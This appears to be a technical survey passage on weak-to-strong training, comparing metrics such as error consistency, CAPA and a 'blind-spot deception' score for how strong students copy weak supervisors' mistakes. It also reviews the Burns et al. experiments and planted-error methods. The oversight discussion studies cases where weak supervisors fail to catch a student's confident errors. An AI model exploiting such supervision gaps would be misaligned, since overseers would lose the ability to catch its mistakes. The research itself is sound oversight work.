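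The control never saw the supervisor's labels, so its score would be zero if the correction removed everything except copying. But the formula assumes that a given model is equally likely to get any item wrong. Suppose instead that 400 of the items are hard and 600 are easy. The supervisor misses 60% of the hard items and 10% of the easy ones, the control misses 25% of the hard items and none of the easy ones, and their mistakes are unrelated within each group. They then share 400 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 60 mistakes, exactly as in the table. The formula predicts only 30 from their overall accuracies of 70% and 90%, and the difference comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard items.

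*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives the general reason. The numerator of error consistency is twice the covariance between whether the model gets an item right and the share of people who do. Error consistency therefore measures whether the model tends to fail on the items that people often fail on. Geirhos and colleagues likewise treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy.

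Student B and the control both have an error consistency of 0.18 with the supervisor, although student B shares 50 more mistakes with the supervisor than the control does. The scores can be equal because error consistency also depends on how far apart two models are in accuracy. The control could not score above 0.41 even if all 100 of its mistakes were also the supervisor's. Student B's accuracy is closer to the supervisor's, so it could score as high as 0.88.

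Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, connect the score to copying with a simple model. One classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, with probability p, and otherwise succeeds or fails at random at a fixed rate. If the two have equal accuracy, error consistency equals p. If they do not, it equals p multiplied by

f = (1 − a₁² − (1 − a₁)²) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

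where a₁ is the accuracy of the classifier that the other copies. In this model, p is also the copier's error rate on the items the other gets wrong, minus its error rate on the items the other gets right. For student A that is 60% − 10%, or 0.50. Student B comes out at 0.17 and the control at 0.14, so the formula assigns a copying probability to a model that copied nothing.

Klein and colleagues note that f is 1 when the reference classifier gets half of its items right, regardless of the other classifier's accuracy, and they recommend choosing test items to meet this condition. In the running example, the experimenter could keep the 300 items the supervisor got wrong and a random 300 that it got right. Error consistency would then equal p for all three students. Student B would score slightly higher than the control (0.17 versus 0.14), but this selection does not correct for some items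 being hard for both the supervisor and the student.

Detecting a gap that small would also take a large test. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When they reanalysed published comparisons of vision models with people, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

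CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) is the probability-based metric from *Great Models Think Alike*. Unlike error consistency, it does not treat two different wrong answers as a match. It uses the same overall formula but replaces both quantities in it. The observed overlap becomes the average, over all items, of

Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, and the sum runs over the options. The expected overlap becomes

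c_exp = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)·(1 − p̄₂)·m

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1) over questions with k options.

In the example of the supervisor with 300 mistakes on four-option questions, the student repeats 120 of them, replaces 90 with other mistakes and corrects 90. Suppose the student also gets 90 of the supervisor's 700 correct items wrong. Error consistency then counts the 610 items both models get right and the 210 both get wrong as agreement, and comes to 0.57. With only top answers recorded, CAPA counts the same 610 items but only the 120 identical mistakes, and comes to 0.44. On a two-answer task, the two metrics are equal if the experimenter uses only top answers.

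CAPA does not correct for shared difficulty either, because its baseline assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options and that all questions are equally hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, since some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to the right one.

Researchers can try to model difficulty instead. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from a large table of right and wrong answers. On HELM and a Hugging Face leaderboard, models' errors were still strongly correlated under baselines that ignored the differences between questions. Adding question difficulties weakened these correlations, because difficulty accounted for much of the apparent similarity.

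This approach needs the answers of many models and counts a question as difficult if most of them miss it. If they miss it because they all learned the same mistake from a common source, the method will attribute that mistake to difficulty. A control student avoids this problem because it estimates what this model would have done without this supervisor.

### Mistakes that only one teacher makes

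The most systematic comparison with control students comes from particle physics, though it concerns distillation from large teachers to small students rather than weak-to-strong training. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) studies jets, the sprays of particles that appear when protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider. A jet tagger is a model that picks out the jets that came from a top quark and treats all others as background.

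They trained six teachers with between 0.7 and 2.7 million parameters and distilled each into five students of about 0.2 million, which gave 30 teacher-student pairs with three training runs each. The students learned from the teacher's predicted probabilities and, with less weight, from the true labels. For every student, they trained a control with the same architecture and recipe, but on the true labels only.

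A mistake in this analysis is a background jet that a tagger accepts as a top jet. To make the taggers comparable, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top jets. They counted mistakes on the 400,000 test jets. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the control did.

The strongest teacher mistakenly accepted about 310 background jets. The control, a student with a standard transformer architecture trained without any teacher, accepted 211 of those, or about 68%. After distillation from that teacher, the student accepted 235, or about 76%. Without the control, 76% would look like heavy copying, but distillation added only about 8 percentage points. Across the 30 teacher-student pairs, distillation added between 6 and 67 of the teacher's mistakes.

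Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added. Among the background jets that the strongest teacher rejected, the same student accepted 303 without a teacher and 100 with one. In the split above, the first part is a small loss and the second is a large gain. This pattern depends on the teacher being better than the control. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is worse than the truth-trained control, so its labels have fewer mistakes to remove.

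Agarwal and colleagues then looked at background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. For each jet, they compared a student distilled from the accepting teacher, one distilled from the rejecting teacher, and one trained without a teacher. The student was more likely to accept the jet if it had learned from the teacher that accepted it. This held for each teacher when the results were averaged over the other teachers, the five students and three runs. Shared difficulty cannot explain the effect, because each comparison uses the same jet and student architecture and changes only the teacher.

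A student can also learn to miss the same top jets as its teacher. The researchers sorted the real top jets into ten equal groups by how confidently the strongest teacher recognised them. In the least confident group, the teacher mistook about half of the jets for background. The control did better than the teacher on this group, and distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

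The study covers one task with two possible answers, and each student was also trained on the true labels, which probably reduced copying. The same comparisons would work in weak-to-strong training, with two weak supervisors of similar accuracy in place of two strong teachers.

### Where weak-to-strong gains come from

*Great Models Think Alike* compares models' answers item by item in a weak-to-strong experiment. It pairs each of four supervisors of roughly one to three billion parameters with each of three students of seven to nine billion, and tests all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with two possible answers per question. The students trained with the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues proposed.

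Before training on any weak labels, the researchers used CAPA to measure how similar each student's mistakes were to its supervisor's. They compared this with the student's gain, which is its accuracy after weak-to-strong training minus its accuracy before. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less like the supervisor's (correlation −0.85). Part of this reflects accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain. When the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation fell to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

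The similarity score varied mainly from task to task and little from pair to pair, so it may be more useful for identifying tasks that suit weak supervision than for choosing a supervisor. The researchers also left out three smaller supervisors because some students had become less accurate after training on those supervisors' labels. The results therefore do not cover supervisors much weaker than their students.

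They divided the test items into four groups, based on whether the supervisor was right and whether a control model trained on correct labels was right. They then measured the accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels in each group.

| Student's accuracy on held-out items | Control right | Control wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97% | 42% |
| Supervisor wrong | 72% | 12% |

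On the items that the supervisor missed and the control answered correctly, the student was right 72% of the time. The supervisor could not have supplied those answers, so the researchers attribute them to knowledge the student already had, which the weak labels drew out. On the other 28%, the student repeated the supervisor's mistakes. On items that both the supervisor and the control missed, the student was nearly always wrong too.

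The published averages allow an estimate of the student's error agreement. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy and the controls 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2% of the items. The supervisor was therefore wrong on 20.8% of the items and both were wrong on 10.8%, so the control made about half of the supervisor's mistakes without seeing its labels. Combining these shares with the student's accuracy in each group gives an error agreement of roughly 60%. The estimate is crude because the accuracies in the table average over tasks with different numbers of mistakes, but it suggests that shared difficulty accounts for most of the overlap in these experiments.

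The top-right cell of the table covers items that the supervisor got right and the control got wrong. The student was right on 42% of these items, which the researchers call complementary knowledge. They compare this with 12% in the cell below, where the supervisor and the control were both wrong, and attribute the 12% mostly to random changes between training runs. The comparison probably overstates how much the student learned from the supervisor, because a second control run would get some of the items that the first one missed right without the supervisor's help. This is more likely to happen on items that the supervisor could answer than on items that both models missed. Several control runs would show how much of the 42% depends on the supervisor.

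Students that learned more of what the supervisor knew also tended to copy more of its mistakes. With Gemma 2 2B as the supervisor, the student Qwen2.5 7B was right on 35% of the items that only the supervisor knew and repeated 25% of the mistakes that only the supervisor made. With the same supervisor, the student Gemma 2 9B was right on 45% and repeated 29%. For each of the four supervisors, the student that repeated the fewest of these mistakes also learned the least, or tied for the least, from the supervisor's correct answers.

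The researchers repeated the breakdown on the items the student had trained on, which was possible because the control, like the supervisor, had trained on the other half of the data. Where the supervisor was wrong and the control right, the student repeated 44% of the supervisor's wrong labels, compared with 28% on new items. Where the supervisor was right and the control wrong, the student followed the supervisor on 59% of items, compared with 42% of new ones. The student relied more on its prior knowledge when the items were new.

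### Measuring confidence without a control

Training controls takes time, and the strong ceiling requires ground truth for a whole training set. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, propose a measure that needs neither, though it still needs correct labels for the test items. It identifies questions on which the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is unsure. They call these "blind-spot deception", although the measure relies on the two models' confidence and doesn't detect intent.

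The test items are pairs of chatbot replies, one of which a person preferred. For each reply, the experimenter takes the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's confidence is then

C = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ is this average for the preferred reply and ℓ₂ for the other, and σ is the function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 means that the model favours the same reply as the person. With a threshold τ, the blind-spot score is the share of the student's mistakes for which

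C_student < 0.5 − τ and |C_supervisor − 0.5| < τ

At τ = 0.25, a case counts as a blind spot if the student gives the correct answer a probability below 0.25 and the supervisor gives it one between 0.25 and 0.75. A broader score also counts cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong. The broader score minus the blind-spot score is the share of the student's mistakes on which both models are confidently wrong.

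Osooli and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as the supervisor and Llama 3.1 8B as the student, on two datasets of human preferences about harmful replies. They trained each model either by fine-tuning on the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning from a reward model, which scores replies. The student's training replies or reward model came from the supervisor's preferences. The table gives their results at τ = 0.25, with the last column calculated from their two scores.

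| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Blind-spot score | Both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 2.9% |
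| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 7.3% | 22.7% |

The last row and the row with the 45.7% score show the same training method on different data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the student's confident mistakes fell almost entirely on items where the supervisor was unsure, while on HH-RLHF most fell on items where the supervisor was also confidently wrong. Accuracy and overall agreement would not distinguish these cases, which need different checks. An unsure supervisor could at least refer the item to someone else, but a confidently wrong one would approve the student's answer.

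The scores depend heavily on τ, which sets both how confident the student must be and how unsure the supervisor must be. The 45.7% score becomes 52.5% at τ = 0.20 and 2.3% at τ = 0.49. The highest-scoring setting on each dataset was the same at every threshold tested. Across the eight settings, the blind-spot score rose with the variance of the student's confidence over repeated rounds of labelling. The rank correlation was 0.93, but the researchers treat it as exploratory because it rests on only eight points.

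Without a control, the measure doesn't show why both models are confidently wrong. The student may have copied the supervisor, the pair may be difficult for any Llama model, or the person's recorded preference may be a mistake. A high blind-spot score also doesn't show that the student's mistakes arose independently of the labels. The labels in these experiments recorded which reply the supervisor preferred but not by how much, so a student could learn a confident preference from a supervisor that only slightly preferred one reply.

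The students in this study also performed close to chance (50%). They made between 2,339 and 2,802 mistakes on 5,000 pairs, so they favoured the preferred reply between 44% and 53% of the time. Many of their mistakes may reflect little more than which reply the model found more probable as text. Applying the same confidence thresholds to a control model trained on true labels would show how many of the confident mistakes come from the supervisor's labels, but it would require the extra training run that the measure was meant to avoid.

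## How copying varies with student size, training time and the training objective

Burns and colleagues are still the main source on how copying changes with student size, because they trained many pairs of models from one family. The models are old now, dating from 2023, but the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. In the main experiments, all the wrong labels were the small models' own mistakes, with no errors planted.

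### More shared mistakes than new ones

Students that trained on the weak labels alone often agreed with the supervisor at a rate above its accuracy, which shows that their mistakes were linked to the supervisor's. On a two-answer task, it also shows how many mistakes they shared. In the notation used earlier, agreement is higher than w exactly when

(1 − w)·Ae > w·(1 − Ac)

The left side is the share of items on which the student repeats a supervisor mistake, and the right side is the share on which the student is wrong and the supervisor is right. These cover all of the student's mistakes, so agreement above w means that the student shares more than half of its mistakes with the supervisor. Agreement is above w for student A, which shares 72% of its mistakes, and below w for student B, which shares 44%.

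This reading applies to the 22 language tasks and the chatbot-preference task because they all have two possible answers. A chess position has many legal moves, so a student can also replace the supervisor's wrong move with a different wrong move. For chess, the inequality shows only that copied mistakes outnumber the student's mistakes on puzzles the supervisor solved.

### Student size

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task. On the language and preference tasks, Burns and colleagues split the test items by whether the supervisor was right, and agreement fell especially sharply on the supervisor's mistakes. This surprised them because the larger students had more capacity to fit the supervisors' labels.

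Lower error agreement in a larger student doesn't prove that the supervisor's labels did less damage, because a larger model would make fewer of these mistakes anyway. In the invented example below, a supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 two-answer items wrong and supervises a small student and a large one.

| Supervisor's 300 mistakes | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-trained control repeats | 180 (60%) | 60 (20%) |
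| Student repeats | 210 (70%) | 150 (50%) |
| Excess error agreement | 10 points | 30 points |
| Accuracy lost to excess error agreement | 3 points | 9 points |

The large student repeats fewer of its supervisor's mistakes than the small one, but training on the supervisor's labels lowers its accuracy three times as much. Burns and colleagues plotted error agreement for their students but not for the ceiling models trained on true labels, so their results don't show whether the students' excess agreement over the ceiling models rose or fell with student size. The missing comparison matters most when the student is about the same size as its supervisor, because high error agreement may then have little to do with the labels.

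PGR gives a partial check because it compares each student with its own ceiling. On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it fell as the student grew, and it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On the preference task, it almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Agreement fell with student size on all three kinds of task, but PGR rose on only one. Larger chess students apparently departed from their supervisors' moves more often, but did not find the best move often enough to keep up with their ceilings.

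On chess, training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some strong students perform worse than the same models did without fine-tuning.

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues got better results by training intermediate models between the supervisor and the student. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled fresh puzzles for a second, larger model, and the second did the same for the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. The same procedure gave only small gains in early tests on language tasks and none on the preference task.

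The overlap in mistakes without supervision may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, even after correcting for chance, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend. Experiments on a newer pair of models therefore need a new control, because the overlap measured on an older pair may underestimate the overlap in the new one.

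### Why larger students might copy less

Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have a hard time fitting a smaller model's mistakes, at least with limited data. This combines two possible explanations, that there is too little data to learn the mistakes and that the mistakes themselves are hard to learn.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with open models, explains the effect of training data in terms of the student's prior. Pretraining has made the task familiar, so the student starts out biased towards answering correctly. But the weak labels are better evidence for answering as the supervisor does, since that rule fits every label. With few labels, the student can keep its initial bias, while with enough of them it should learn to copy the supervisor.

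*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports the second half of this account. Some of its language models learned from smaller teachers, on between 8 and 512 billion tokens of text. These larger students beat their teachers only when this data was limited. With enough data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The paper explains that a larger model can represent whatever function the teacher computes, and after enough examples it reproduces that function everywhere. This doesn't explain why the student is better than the teacher before that point. The experiments also differ greatly from fine-tuning on 50,000 chess puzzles, so they give no estimate of how many weak labels would be too many. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is theoretical and finds that, in a simple linear model, the number of weakly labelled examples can by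 itself produce a gain over the supervisor.

An experiment with very few labels also fits this account. Burns and colleagues prompted students with five weakly labeled examples, without fine-tuning, and averaged the results over seven language tasks. The largest students did about as well this way as with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. A student can learn what the task is from five examples, but very little about where the supervisor goes wrong. Prompts with correct labels still gave better results, so even five weak labels did some harm.

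The other explanation is that small models' mistakes are hard for a large model to predict, perhaps because the large model has no internal feature that tracks where a small model makes mistakes. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this explanation, in which errors outside the strong model's main internal representations do not carry over, however closely the strong model fits its training labels.

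Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels to make the supervisor's answers harder to predict. The students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end, so reducing imitation is evidently not enough to improve accuracy. Stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank fine-tuning, which all limit how closely a model can fit its training data, brought no clear improvement either.

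If the larger students were protected from copying mistakes because small models are hard to predict, that protection may not extend to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

The warning changes how to read the trend with size. A small model's mistakes may become harder to simulate as the student grows. Human mistakes may well become easier, since larger models are better at predicting human writing, and error agreement could then rise with student size instead of falling. The paper's first experiments with artificial errors, covered in the next section, point in this direction. The paper proposes testing this directly by having people with a weak grasp of the material, such as third-grade children, supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results are similar.

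### Training time

When the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, its test accuracy usually kept rising through training. When it was much larger, accuracy often fell partway through the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues measured the drop by saving the student at many steps and finding the one with the highest accuracy on ground truth. They call this cheating because choosing that step requires the correct answers, but it shows how much accuracy the student lost in later training.

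| Task and training | Best step compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | last step | about 5 points |
| Language tasks | last step | 15 points |
| Language tasks | step chosen using weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gap between the models | step chosen using weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, large gap, with the confidence loss | step chosen using weak labels | about 5 points |

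In practice, an experimenter can use weak labels to decide when to stop training, by choosing the step at which the student best matches the supervisor on held-out items. This recovers only part of the lost performance, because the supervisor makes its usual mistakes on those items too. A student that is learning to repeat them scores better, so training continues.

These gains are in points of PGR. If the ceiling is 20 accuracy points above the supervisor, a gain of 15 PGR points equals 3 accuracy points.

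The gains from stopping training when accuracy peaks are indirect evidence of copying and could be off in either direction. They are somewhat too large because the best of many noisy test scores is partly due to luck, as acknowledged in the paper. They also miss any copying that took place before the peak, because a student can learn the task and the supervisor's mistakes at the same time, and its accuracy rises as long as it learns the task faster.

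Measuring error agreement at each checkpoint gives more direct evidence. If copying causes the drop in accuracy, error agreement should rise as accuracy falls, while the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers holds steady or rises. If the student starts to miss items that the supervisor got right, something else is also wrong. A control student trained on true labels and saved at the same steps would show whether the drop comes from the weak labels or from the training settings.

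### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from a weak label, and the confidence loss offsets part of that penalty. For a yes/no question x, Burns and colleagues define it as

L = (1 − α)·CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α·CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the supervisor's, which is the weak label. f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula can also be written with a single target:

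L = CE(f(x), (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x))

So at each training step, the student learns from a blend of the weak label and its own current answer.

Suppose the right answer is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The student gives it 0.3, which rounds to 0. Ordinary training pulls the student from 0.3 towards 0.8. If α, the weight on the student's rounded answer, is 0.5, the target falls to 0.4. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.2, which pushes the student further towards "no". Even if the supervisor were certain of "yes", the target would rise only to 0.25. When α is at least 0.5, a weak label alone cannot pull the student from below 0.5 to above it.

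The same arithmetic also reinforces the student's own mistakes. If the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student wrongly gives it 0.6, then with α = 0.75 the target is about 0.83, and the student becomes more sure of its wrong answer. The method therefore helps only when the student is usually right where it disagrees with the supervisor.

The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the student first learns from the labels what the task is. The cut-off for rounding is adjusted so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "yes", instead of being fixed at 0.5. This suits tasks with equal numbers of both answers. The balancing made little difference for most pairs and datasets but a significant one in a few.

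With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell significantly, mainly because students repeated fewer of its mistakes. The early-stopping results in the table above are consistent with this, since with a large gap between the models, the student lost much less accuracy late in training.

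The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. It also did little, or did harm, on datasets where larger models scored worse even when trained on ground truth. The rule that half of each batch should be "yes" has no simple equivalent in chess, where the answer is one of many moves. The paper's best results on the chess and preference tasks came from other methods. On the preference task, the best method was to first fine-tune the student on the text of the replies, ignoring which one people preferred, and this improved PGR by 10 to 20 points.

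Wen and colleagues found a related limit in one of the methods their AI agents discovered. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the supervisor's confidence and partly from the untrained student's answers, and then trains the student on corrected labels. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small open models, but on Claude Sonnet 4.0 the untrained model's preferences between replies were too faint to correct the labels. The team had the model answer in a single token without reasoning first, and they suspect that a better way of asking would have produced a stronger signal.

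### Was copying the main limit on accuracy?

Optimists stress that strong students consistently beat their supervisors, and that simple methods widen the margin. Critics note that in the same results, when a strong student is wrong, its supervisor is usually wrong too. They conclude that learned supervisor mistakes were already the main thing holding the students back. Optimists answer that larger students ignored more of those mistakes, and that a student can miss a hard question without having learned the mistake from its supervisor.

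The critics' starting point is sound, since the high agreement that Burns and colleagues often found implies that the student shared most of its mistakes with the weak supervisor. Showing that the student learned those mistakes from the supervisor requires a control.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* includes a control trained on true labels, although its experiment used newer open models with a smaller gap between them. The published averages allow a rough breakdown of the trained student's mistakes. Both columns are percentages of all test items.

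| Who was right | Size of group | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and control | 76.3% | 2.3% |
| Supervisor only | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Control only | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 9.5% |

The supervisor also missed about three-quarters of the items the student got wrong, as the critics would expect, but the control missed most of those items too. Only about a sixth of the student's mistakes (the 2.8% in the third row) are ones that the supervisor made and the control did not, and some of those come from random differences between training runs.

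Copying looks more important when students are compared with the ceiling, the accuracy of controls trained on correct labels. The students averaged 82.5% accuracy and the controls 86.3%, a shortfall of 3.8 points. Students repeated the supervisor's mistakes on 12.3% of all items and controls on 10.8%, so excess error agreement accounts for about 1.5 points of the shortfall. The rounded figures in the table leave another 1.2 points that could come from copying or other causes. Copying therefore accounts for roughly 40 to 70% of the shortfall, but only a small part of all the students' mistakes. These students were trained with the confidence loss, and ordinary training might have led to more copying.

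The evidence favours the critics for the widest gap between student and supervisor in the original experiments. Ordinary training left about 75 points of PGR unrecovered, and the confidence loss recovered roughly 55 of them with the same labels. The student must already have been able to give many of those right answers, and fitting the weak labels had suppressed them. Agreement between student and supervisor changed mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong, so copying was probably the largest limit in that setting.

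For the preference task, neither reading has much support. Stopping at the best step gained only about 5 points of PGR. Adding the extra fine-tuning on the text of the replies brought the total to between 30 and 40%, still leaving most of the gap unrecovered. The supervisor's mistakes on this task may be easy to learn from the start, or the student's knowledge of what people prefer may be harder to draw out. The error agreement of a control trained on true labels would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results do not include it. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concludes from these weak results that training on human judgements in the usual way is likely to work poorly for systems more capable than people.

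### Later experiments on open models

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. All the models were nearly perfect on four of them, and the student always did better than its supervisor on the other 21. Scores were areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so these PGRs are not directly comparable with those based on accuracy.

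The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI estimates that its two models are about as far apart as pairs for which Burns and colleagues also saw little effect, so this result does not contradict theirs.

EleutherAI also tried to limit copying by having the trained student relabel its own training items, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. It also tried dropping the 10% of items where simple classifiers on the strong model's activations disagreed most with the weak label. Neither method consistently helped. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. That is possible, but failed remedies are weak evidence for it, because students could still be copying mistakes that none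 of these remedies removed. PGR would not reveal this copying.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models overfit to wrong labels on two mathematics benchmarks, in experiments with models from three families. Removing the wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then does poorly on hard problems. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and on some models it recovers the whole performance gap.

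Few papers report how many of the supervisor's natural mistakes a strong student repeats. Burns and colleagues plotted this in 2023, but most papers use PGR as their main measure. Since then, *Great Models Think Alike* has provided enough detail for the rough estimate given earlier, while the blind-spot scores of Osooli and colleagues cover only confident mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *ErrOPD* (2026) counts the errors that pass from teacher to student, but it studies distillation and uses errors that the experimenters planted.

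## Planting errors of chosen simplicity in the labels

When an experimenter replaces one weak supervisor with another, the new one makes a different number of mistakes, on different items, and the student may find them easier or harder to predict. If the student then copies more of them, the experimenter can't tell which change was responsible. Planting errors avoids this problem. The experimenter starts from correct labels, makes some of them wrong by a known rule, and can then change the rule while keeping the number of errors fixed.

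### The procedure

For a task with two possible answers, the steps are:

1. Take items with known correct answers and choose an error rate, such as 30%. To compare planted errors with a real supervisor's, use that supervisor's error rate.
2. Choose several rules for picking the items that get a wrong label. One rule might pick items at random, and another the 30% with the longest prompts.
3. Flip the labels that each rule picks in the training set, then apply the same rule to the held-out items. The rule now takes the supervisor's place, and its wrong answers on the held-out items are the mistakes a student could copy.
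4. Check how well the student model can predict the wrong labels. Fine-tune a fresh copy of it to predict the planted label when the prompt also states the correct answer, and test this copy on held-out items.
5. Train one student per rule with identical settings, and a control student on ground truth.
6. Compare accuracy and error agreement on the held-out items.

All the students see the same number of wrong labels, so a difference between them larger than the variation between random seeds must come from the rule. One control can serve every rule, but the experimenter has to count its error agreement separately for each rule, because the rules put mistakes on different items.

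### Simulation difficulty

Step 4 measures simulation difficulty, which is how hard it is for a given student to predict the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues stress that this depends on both the supervisor and the student, so the same labels can be easy for one model to predict and hard for another. If two strong models are equally good at a task, they expect the one that is better at imitating the labels to be less accurate after ordinary fine-tuning.

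In a related result for linear models learning from several supervisors, *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that the amount of overlap between the supervisors' raw errors does not determine the student's accuracy. The same overlap is compatible with every accuracy the student could reach.

A convenient score for the check in step 4 is the average of the copy's accuracy on the planted wrong labels and its accuracy on the correct ones. If the errors are unpredictable, the copy can do no better than always repeat the correct answer from its prompt. It then predicts all of the correct labels and none of the wrong ones, for a score of 50%. A copy that has found the rule scores 100%. The copy should train on as many items as the student will, since a pattern that is undetectable in 1,000 items may be obvious in 50,000.

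The check gives the copy the correct answer, so it tests only whether the model can identify which labels are wrong. In ordinary training, a student must also work out the correct answer before it can reverse it. If a small student does no better than chance on long questions, a rule that flips the labels of those questions will give it an error agreement of about 50%, even if it has learned the rule.

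### Two extremes at a 30% error rate

Suppose a student could get every item right if it trained on ground truth, and the planted labels are 70% correct.

If the flips are random, nothing in a new question shows whether its label would be wrong. The student can memorise individual wrong labels, as the models in Du and colleagues' addition experiment did, but it can't apply them to new items. A student that learns the truth answers every held-out item correctly, so it agrees with the 70% of planted labels that are correct and has an error agreement of 0%.

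If the flipped labels are on the longest 30% of prompts, the student can learn to give the true label for shorter prompts and the opposite label for longer ones. This rule fits every training label, while always giving the true label fits only 70%, so training favours the first rule.

| Which labels are wrong | What the student learns | Accuracy | Agreement | Error agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
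| A random 30% | The truth | 100% | 70% | 0% | 1 |
| The longest 30% of prompts | The truth | 100% | 70% | 0% | 1 |
| The longest 30% of prompts | The truth, reversed for long prompts | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Real students make mistakes of their own, and random flips are equally likely on easy and hard items. A student with 85% accuracy will therefore have an error agreement of about 15% even if it copies nothing.

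The experimenter should count the student's top answers here rather than average its probabilities. If 30% of yes/no labels are randomly flipped, the student minimises its training loss by giving the true answer a probability of 0.7 on every item. Its top answers are then all correct, but it gives the planted wrong answers an average probability of 0.3, which looks like copying.

### Rules that are only partly reliable

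A small model may get most, but not all, questions with a negation wrong. An experimenter can plant errors that imitate this by picking a group of items that the student can recognise, such as those with a negation, and flipping a random share of the labels in that group.

With enough data, a student that can recognise the group but finds no pattern in the errors within it will do best by giving the majority answer. It should answer every item in the group truthfully if fewer than half of the labels are wrong, and reverse every answer if more than half are. All four rows below have an overall error rate of 30%.

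| Size of the group | Labels wrong within it | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 30% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 75% of items | 40% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 50% of items | 60% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 30% of items | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the student does worse than the labels it learned from because it copies all the planted mistakes and also reverses the correct labels in the group. Accuracy changes by 50 points between the second and third rows although the error rate stays the same, so an experimenter needs to report more than the rate and the feature behind the errors. The student in this example has unlimited data and no bias toward the truth. A pretrained student that has already learned the task may keep giving the right answers for longer.

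### Linear classifiers on SciQ

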